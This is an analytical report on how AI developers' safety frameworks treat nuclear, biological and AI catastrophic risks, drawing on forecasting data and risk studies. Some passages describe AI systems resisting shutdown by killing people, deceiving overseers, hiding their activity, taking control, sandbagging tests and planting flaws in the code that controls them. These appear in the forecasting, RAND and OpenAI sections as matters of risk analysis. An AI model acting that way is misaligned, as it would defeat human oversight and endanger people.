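# Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as catastrophic risks in AI developers' safety frameworks

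## What is being compared, and how to read a ranking out of a safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September, calling it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve had done so by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research institute GovAI. They add that legislators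 in California, New York and the European Union have built on the companies' frameworks.

The frameworks concern catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large harm, up to human extinction. Each developer and legislature sets a different minimum for what counts as catastrophic. In public debate, people usually compare such harms from AI with two older dangers, nuclear war and pandemics, and developers carried this comparison into their frameworks unevenly. Biological weapons became the standard test case, while some current frameworks have no threshold for nuclear weapons. Developers do not publish a ranked list of catastrophes, so readers have to infer from the rules which ones a company takes most seriously.

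### How a framework works

A safety framework starts from a threat model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to a particular harm, including who acts, with what help, and to what effect. For example, a person with a biology degree and no experience of weapons might spend some months asking a chatbot how to grow and release a dangerous virus. From the threat model, the developer derives a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. In this example, the threshold might be the point at which the chatbot's advice makes a real difference to that person's chance of success.

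The developer then tests the model. It might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, ask both to plan the same laboratory work, and have experts mark the plans. The gap between the groups' results is the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Developers typically test during training, before release and again afterwards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Testing needs to start before release because staff can misuse a model, and thieves can steal it, while it is still inside the company.

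If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to put safeguards in place. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, such as filters on dangerous questions and answers, or checks on who may open an account. Others protect the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filters. Someone with authority then reviews the test results and safeguards and decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or, in the strictest version, stop training until the safeguards are adequate. Google DeepMind outlines its framework in much the same order: detect when a model reaches a listed level, have a plan ready for that moment, and involve outsiders where appropriate.

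A safety framework covers a harm only if the company has written a threat model for it, which describes how the harm could happen. Without one, the company has nothing to set a threshold on or test, so the framework leaves the harm out, however large it might be.

### Three uses of the same two disasters

People may mention nuclear war and pandemics in a discussion of AI for quite different purposes, but often they want to convey the size of the risk. In 2023, the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without explaining how AI would cause extinction.

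At other times they mean disasters that AI could help cause. For example, a model could teach someone to make a virus. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI-enabled cyberattacks that make war more likely. The weapons thresholds in the frameworks concern this kind of disaster. A threshold for biological weapons is about a pandemic that the developer's model helps cause, so it doesn't show whether AI in general is as dangerous as a pandemic.

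Regulation of the older dangers also serves as a model for AI. Some people want an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Anthropic based its early "AI Safety Levels" on laboratory biosafety levels.

A comparison can hold for one of these purposes and fail for another. AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons but much harder to police, because an AI model is a file that anyone can copy, while uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh. A company might also find that its model can't help bomb-makers, and drop nuclear weapons from its tests, without thinking nuclear war is a small danger.

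### Existential risks and risk factors

In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would each destroy that potential. Ord deliberately excludes a new dark age from which humanity eventually recovers, however many people die. A developer's framework can therefore cover many harms that are catastrophic but not existential.

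Some things make an existential catastrophe more likely without amounting to one. A war between great powers might leave humanity's potential intact and still drive both sides to build worse weapons, or wreck the cooperation they would need against some other danger. Ord's term for this is an existential risk factor: something that raises the total existential risk, whether or not it could end humanity by itself. To measure a factor F, Ord compares the world as it is with a world in which F is as low as it could be:

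contribution of F = P(X | F at its present level) − P(X | F at its minimum)

X stands for an existential catastrophe within some period, and P(X | …) for its probability under the stated condition. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#72*, Ord described the same idea as a button that rules out great-power war for the coming century, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of the total risk. Ord puts the total at one in six, so great-power war would contribute one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, which is more than most of the individual risks in *The Precipice*. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reviewers' notes that quotes the passage, lists the guess among claims for which the chapter offers little or no support.

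These contributions overlap, so they may not add up to the total. If one button has already removed a danger, a second button that would have removed the same danger lowers the total by less than it would have alone.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied the idea to AI systems that already existed or were close. One route it describes is a race between states to lead in AI, which could discourage safety precautions, make physical conflict more likely and divert resources from reducing other existential risks. None of this requires human-level general intelligence. AI can also be a danger in its own right through loss of control, in which people become unable to reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. AI therefore falls on both sides of Ord's distinction, which makes any simple ranking of risks unreliable.

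### The same deaths in two accounts

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, and an AI system that escapes human control could each kill 100 million people over the next twenty years, and that at most one of them will happen, so their probabilities can be added. The pandemic would have a 2% chance without AI, but AI models that help people make viruses raise this to 5%. Nuclear war has a 3% chance, which AI does not affect, and loss of control has a 1% chance. The total is 9%, or nine million expected deaths.

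Three million of those expected deaths come from pandemics that would not happen without AI. A health ministry would count them as pandemic deaths because a virus causes them. Under Ord's formula, which works just as well for catastrophes of this size as for existential ones, they count toward AI risk, since the total risk is 9% as things stand and would be 5% without AI, a difference of 4 points. But they also count toward pandemic risk under the same formula, since the total would be 4% without engineered pandemics, a difference of 5 points. The deaths could also be left out of both categories, if an epidemiologist estimates pandemic risk from the record before AI and an AI researcher counts only loss of control.

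| Risk (percentage points) | By what kills | By Ord's formula | By separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 12 | 6 |

The true total is 9. Adding up the formula's results counts the three disputed points twice, while adding up the specialists' figures leaves them out. Each of the formula's results correctly gives the risk that would vanish if that one threat were removed, but it is a mistake to add them together. The underlying risks are the same in all three columns, yet AI ranks last in two of them and ahead of nuclear war in the third.

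How much AI contributes also depends heavily on the size of the risks it worsens. Here it multiplies a 2% risk by two and a half, which adds three percentage points. Multiplying a 0.01% risk by the same amount would add only 0.015 points. Ord makes this argument about climate change in the interview, saying that a risk factor does most of its damage by worsening risks that are already large.

The risk one developer's model adds, given the models others have already released, is usually called marginal risk. If five companies sell models equally good at helping with viruses, and an attacker needs only one of them, removing any one model leaves the pandemic risk at 5%. Each company can then correctly report that its own model adds nothing, even though the five together add three percentage points. It makes sense for a company to ask about marginal risk, since it controls only its own model,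 but marginal risk can be close to zero for every company while the total risk grows.

Real estimates have the same difficulty. Ord's list of risks has a single entry for AI, "unaligned artificial intelligence". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, points out that this might cover only AI systems that seize power, or might also include people who misuse AI and AI systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. *A critique of The Precipice* describes two people disagreeing over which risk should come first. One chooses AI because it is the most probable catastrophe and might come without warning. The other chooses nuclear war because it could come sooner and would leave the survivors exposed to the other risks. The critique finds nothing in Ord's chapter that would settle the dispute non-arbitrarily.

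A developer's framework is closer to the formula than to the health ministry's accounts. In the example, its entry for biological weapons would cover the three points that AI adds and leave the other two to governments. A developer there would have good reason to set a threshold for pandemics and none for nuclear war, even though nuclear war was the more likely of the two before AI. So when a real company tests for biological weapons and not for nuclear ones, the natural reading is that it has made a judgement about what its models add to each risk. Whether that judgement is right depends on whether the company has looked at all the routes by which AI could make a nuclear war more likely, or only at help with building a bomb.

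### Five signs of an implicit ranking

An implicit ranking is the order of priority that one can infer from a framework's rules when its authors have not written the order down. It shows in five places:

1. Whether the risk has a capability threshold. Without one, the developer has promised no particular test and no particular safeguard.
2. How large the harm must be before it counts. Some authors set the bar in deaths or money and others in looser words. A bar that requires many deaths in a single event shuts out harm that builds up slowly.
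3. What security the risk calls for. The research organisation RAND has a scale of security levels for model weights, on which level 4 would protect against theft by states. A developer that plans for spies in one case and only for ordinary criminals in another has ranked the two.
4. Whether the risk can halt development. A halt costs a company more than any filter does, so this sign deserves the most weight.
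5. How often the developer tests for it: on every new model, on a fixed schedule, or only when someone suspects a problem.

All five can mislead. A missing threshold may mean that the company thinks the risk is small, or that it deals with it elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for instance, notes that Google has other safety practices for risks outside its framework. Anthropic did not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund could only suggest that the company had come to think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

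Strict rules can give a company a motive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold, because doing so would require very costly security or a halt. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. A severe rule on paper may therefore overstate how the company would act, and so may a promise to stop. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but a footnote allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and the 2026 version no longer contains the promise. Frequency of testing is probably the weakest of the five signs, since it partly reflects how easy a test is to run. A set of virology questions is easy to run on every new model, but nobody has an equally convenient test for whether people are gradually losing influence over events.

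Any ranking also needs a date, because developers revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, the latest in April 2026. The changes can be large. In a single revision, Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons, added a category for sabotage by AI models, and split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones.

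## The 2023 extinction statement and the probability estimates behind it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed it by the time Goudarzi (2023) reported it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In March more than a thousand people had signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the May statement made no such request. According to its preamble, the organisers kept the statement short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern.

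The signatories included the heads of the three companies that went on to publish the best-known safety frameworks: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. At least some people who knew nuclear weapons well accepted the comparison with nuclear war. The signatories included Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Christine Parthemore, who heads the Council on Strategic Risks, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who models nuclear winter.

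The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) comes closest to explaining why the statement names pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI. In it, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said, "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and added that it was not too early to build institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He also pointed out that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and called for the same effort on AI. Both reasons concern how to respond to a danger, not how likely AI is to kill everyone or how that likelihood compares with those of pandemics and nuclear war.

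The headline on the same press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the statement itself by claiming that the risks were similar in size. Much of the press read the statement that way too. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* is typical. Hendrycks also told CBS that malicious people could use AI to design bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, which made a pandemic a possible result of AI as well as a comparison for it.

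### Ord's figures

The signatories attached no probabilities to their statement. The best-known earlier figures comparing the three dangers are from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, which includes permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction, at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. His estimate for AI is therefore a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. Ord asked readers not to treat the figures as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

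Four years later, *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) reassessed the main risks. Ord thought the danger of nuclear war had grown, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race, while the danger from climate change had shrunk. The changes for pandemics were mixed, since COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but had also sped up vaccine development. The public had become much more aware of the dangers of AI. Ord described the direction of these changes without giving new probabilities, and the changes would have to be very large to alter the ranking of the risks. If the nuclear figure tripled, it would still be less than a tenth of the figure for engineered pandemics.

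### The forecasting tournament

Ord's numbers are one philosopher's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, collected judgements from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, some months before the statement. Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on questions settled within about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

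Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they debated their reasons, wrote up the best case for the team's view and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. It also wanted to reward accuracy, but forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. For the distant questions it therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer and are scored on how accurate those predictions are.

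Participants answered the questions about engineered pathogens separately, in one survey before the tournament and another after it, without discussing them or giving written reasons. The institute's funders worried that discussing how a virus could kill a tenth of humanity might produce usable ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey.

The table gives the median answers beside Ord's. The AI medians come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute and lists Ord's figures next to them. The nuclear medians come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and the pathogen medians from Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

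| Who, and when | Outcome | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100: more than 10% of people die within five years | 4% | 0.8% | 2.13% |
| Experts in each field, 2022 | The same | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100: fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
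| Experts in each field, 2022 | The same | 0.55% | 1% | 3% |

In the expert rows, AI experts supplied the AI figure, nuclear experts the nuclear figure and biorisk experts the pathogen figure, so no single group of experts gave the ranking across each row. If people who study a danger tend to rate it highly, the ranking also depends on which field does so most. The superforecasters' figures are safer to compare across risks because mostly the same people answered every question.

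### Why the order changes

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Among the experts AI comes first on both measures, while nuclear weapons drop from second place to third. (Bridget Williams writes that every group in the tournament rated biological risk the least likely to cause extinction. The specialists' own medians, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, do not fit that, though with seven biorisk experts it would be unwise to lean on the difference.)

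Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows roughly how often people expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction, though a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view. For the superforecasters, this gives extinction in about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes, 1 in 80 engineered-pathogen catastrophes and 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. For the experts, the figures are about 1 in 15, 1 in 3 and 1 in 4.

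The forecasters explained the low figure for nuclear war in their written arguments. Even killing a tenth of humanity would take either a great many warheads aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Killing everyone would be far harder, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and nobody has a reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or small Pacific islands. How bad a nuclear winter would be is very uncertain. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would.

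Participants who gave high estimates for AI thought an AI system might keep acting after the first disaster. It might kill people to prevent them from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to live, and it might have to succeed only once. Sceptics answered that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. The same obstacle makes extinction from nuclear war unlikely, but it matters less against an opponent that can keep trying. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether AI's effects would stop when people stopped using it, as a weapon's do, or whether AI would keep acting against people as an enemy would. There are no written arguments for pathogens, so it is hard to say why biorisk experts thought extinction so much more likely than superforecasters did.

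Some people think even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction is far too high. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, by a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, estimates the annual risk by multiplying three numbers: a 1.31% chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that the world then cannot grow enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage ends in extinction. The product is about 5.5 in ten billion. It then takes the geometric mean of this and a lower figure based on the death tolls of past wars, which gives about 6 in a trillion. The superforecasters' 0.074% is roughly 1 in 100,000 a year, more than a million times higher.

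Most of that gap comes from the one-in-a-million factor and the record of past wars, nearly all of which were fought without nuclear weapons. The author concedes that any model giving so small a risk deserves scepticism, because the chance that the model is wrong will be much larger than the risk it estimates. The dispute is entirely about extinction. The calculation uses an annual chance of nuclear detonation close to the historical rate, and a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to ending the species.

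### How much weight the tournament can bear

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that four months of paid argument would bring experts and superforecasters together, but it did not. Few participants changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the two groups ended furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

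There are good reasons to doubt that the experts represent their fields. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which fear of AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The answer format also matters. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, most of whom already had considered views or were used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this on them.

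Forecasters who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately people predict others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their high scores may only show that they know each other's views.

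Comparing both groups' forecasts with later events is a better test. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, does this for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Across three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

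The data are only weak evidence that the experts deserve more trust about extinction as well. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because the experts were more wrong about some other things, such as the price of green hydrogen. More importantly, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far gives little indication of whose long-run estimates to believe.

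In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. By the group's own estimates, a superforecaster who now expects such systems within decades should therefore put the risk several times higher than in 2022. The superforecasters would still be well below the experts, so the two groups' disagreement is not mainly about how fast AI will improve.

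The tournament also bears on the signatories' claim that AI deserves priority. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought it less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. Asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded at the margin. If so, someone can fully agree with the statement and still think nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe.

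### RAND's search for a mechanism

A week after the statement appeared, the computer scientist Andrew Ng complained that probabilities do not show how AI would kill people. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) named bias, lost jobs and concentrated power as real risks, but wrote of AI, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction."

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would want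 to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war and could rebuild, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Even if aimed at the places with the most to burn, the warheads would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few of them to irradiate all the world's farmland.

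Disease came closer to being a plausible cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100%, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI system would have to reach them some other way.

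The team found that speeding up ordinary warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. Other greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI system would have to get these gases produced without international monitors noticing.

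Vermeer adds that none of this could happen by accident. The AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep going after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks somebody could nevertheless build a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to. But Vermeer opposes halting AI development over this risk, and would rather cut the number of warheads, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics.

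This partly answers Ng. Two of the three routes to extinction remained possible but very difficult, while nuclear war failed as a route. Nuclear war therefore seems the least likely risk on the statement's list to cause extinction, as it does in Ord's figures and the experts' medians.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's reply, objects that an advanced AI system would not be limited to the three methods a RAND team considered. It also argues that the team should have asked whether AI could take control, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later by any means, so the paper considers the bar far lower than RAND supposed. It adds that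 the full RAND report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article. The report treats both AI-generated deception of the people who can order a nuclear strike and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, and sets them aside only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

A commenter objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods of extinction. The objection is fair, but the limit matters to anyone using the study to judge the risk from AI. Permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died, and RAND's method cannot detect it. The Rotterdam example is weaker evidence than it was meant to be, however, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the death toll doesn't show how an AI system would acquire a comparable force. Two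 of RAND's four conditions, control of physical systems and human helpers, address much the same problem. RAND treats as one of the main difficulties what the Observatory treats as the likely first step, and neither estimates its probability.

### Is AI more like a nuclear winter?

Another objection accepts that AI is dangerous but disputes which part of a nuclear war it resembles. *Today's AI Threat* (2024), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack repeats a mistake of the early Cold War, when people thought mainly about the explosions and only later about the consequences for climate and food. The essay likens AI to those later consequences because its disruption spreads, in ways that are hard to foresee, through systems on which everyone depends. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media,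 all of which are already here. It also warns that imagining AI as a bomb may encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

Hendrycks had partly answered this in advance. The 2023 press release lists misinformation and disempowerment among AI's immediate risks, and Hendrycks asked governments to confront the threat of extinction as well as those harms. The signatories also did not mention explosions. The tournament's forecasts of nuclear catastrophe took nuclear winter into account, too. Many of the forecasters thought nuclear weapons could kill a tenth of humanity either through nuclear winter or through a large number of strikes on cities.

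The new analogy also has a weakness. A nuclear winter starts with somebody's decision to launch, which governments can concentrate on preventing, but disinformation spreads without any such moment. This difference shows why the objection matters for safety frameworks. A capability threshold works best when a particular ability, such as giving useful advice on making a virus, leads to a particular disaster. If the harm instead accumulates from many small disruptions, testing may never produce an alarming result.

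### The missing historical record

Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". This reaction is common, and one argument for it is that the two older dangers have a history that can be used to estimate how often they occur, while AI does not.

That history gave the tournament's forecasters little to base their estimates on. No nuclear weapon has caused a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, so the most common base rate was zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and still others excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team noted that these choices alone could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters considered near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each one had come, and governments may be keeping others secret. Engineered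 pathogens present much the same problem, since nobody is known to have killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon.

Using the historical record of natural pandemics, several teams calculated that if the past rate continued, there would be a 20 to 24% chance by 2100 of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. They mostly set that figure aside. The median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts, largely because participants expected modern medicine to do better than medieval medicine.

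So history gives no firm probability for any of the three dangers at the scale the statement was about. In the nuclear case, though, researchers know how many warheads exist and what each can destroy, so Vermeer's team could set an upper limit on the damage. Nobody can draw up a similar inventory for an AI system more capable than any yet built. The forecasts reflect this difference. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of two for nuclear weapons and nearly six for AI.

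## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its five tests for a tracked risk

Seven months after Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI published a "beta" version of its safety framework. OpenAI (2023) listed four kinds of risk to track: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without human direction. The list therefore included engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, but only as things a model might help someone make. OpenAI described the four categories as the minimum set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It thought the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

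Staff were to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

### From four categories to three

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework with version 2, the first revision according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangers into tracked categories and research categories. For each tracked category, OpenAI has set thresholds and safeguards, and it runs tests before each major release. For research categories, it promises only to work on threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries where it can.

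| In the 2023 beta | In version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category |
| Persuasion | Removed |
| Model autonomy: AI research | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" |
| Model autonomy: surviving and copying itself | Research category |
| Model autonomy: long tasks without direction | Research category |
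| Search for "unknown unknowns" | Removed |

Version 2 also adds two research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it would in real use. It could undermine safeguards by, for example, planting flaws in the code that controls it.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tracked risks because much of the evidence is classified and the physical obstacles to building a bomb are large. It still trains its models to refuse questions about building these weapons, and checks that they do. But it has set no High or Critical level for nuclear help. If a model did provide such help, OpenAI plans to "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government.

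The change in how the framework treats self-copying models matters more for loss of control. Under the beta, a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction was rated critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the rating. Under version 2, OpenAI plans to respond to much the same ability by making it a tracked category. OpenAI says the threat models are not yet mature enough for tracking. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that some experts praised version 2 for its stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. Version 2 gives the subject its own entry and a fuller definition, but it drops the one rule that could have stopped development.

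OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework. In the 2023 beta, it rated a model high if the model could persuade people as well as a "country-wide change agent", which could change the outcome of elections. It rated a model critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and thought such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". By 2025 OpenAI had concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which require a specific kind of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It now relies on usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and on investigating influence operations. These measures mostly take effect after release, whereas the beta called for tests beforehand.

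Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and its harms are more ambiguous than those of a weapons attack. The researcher's point about measurement is a good one, but OpenAI's own point about severity is harder to accept, since someone who could control a nation-state could easily cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI may now think models will never be that persuasive, but it has not given that as a reason.

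### The five tests

OpenAI tracks a risk if it passes five tests, which draw partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal route by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
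4. Net new: the outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at least on that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the event happens, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

OpenAI considers its definition of severe harm a high bar, chosen so that the worst risks get the most attention. The bar is still far below extinction. Thousands of deaths are enough to meet it, while the forecasting tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, roughly a hundred thousand times as many people. The definition also has no time limit, so a harm that killed thousands over twenty years would be severe enough. Its slowness would matter only under a separate test, which requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

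The table below applies the tests to four scenarios. Verdicts marked "OpenAI" follow from OpenAI's categories or stated reasons. Those marked "Inferred" are the author's reading of OpenAI's wording, where the company has published no verdict.

| Test | A novice makes a known pathogen | Terrorists build a nuclear device | AI advice escalates a nuclear crisis | People slowly lose influence to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
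| Plausible | Yes (OpenAI) | Unclear (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, though disputed (inferred) |
| Measurable | Yes (OpenAI) | No (OpenAI) | Only in part (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Severe | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Net new | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Only in its last stage (inferred) |
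| Place in version 2 | Tracked | Research category | None | None |

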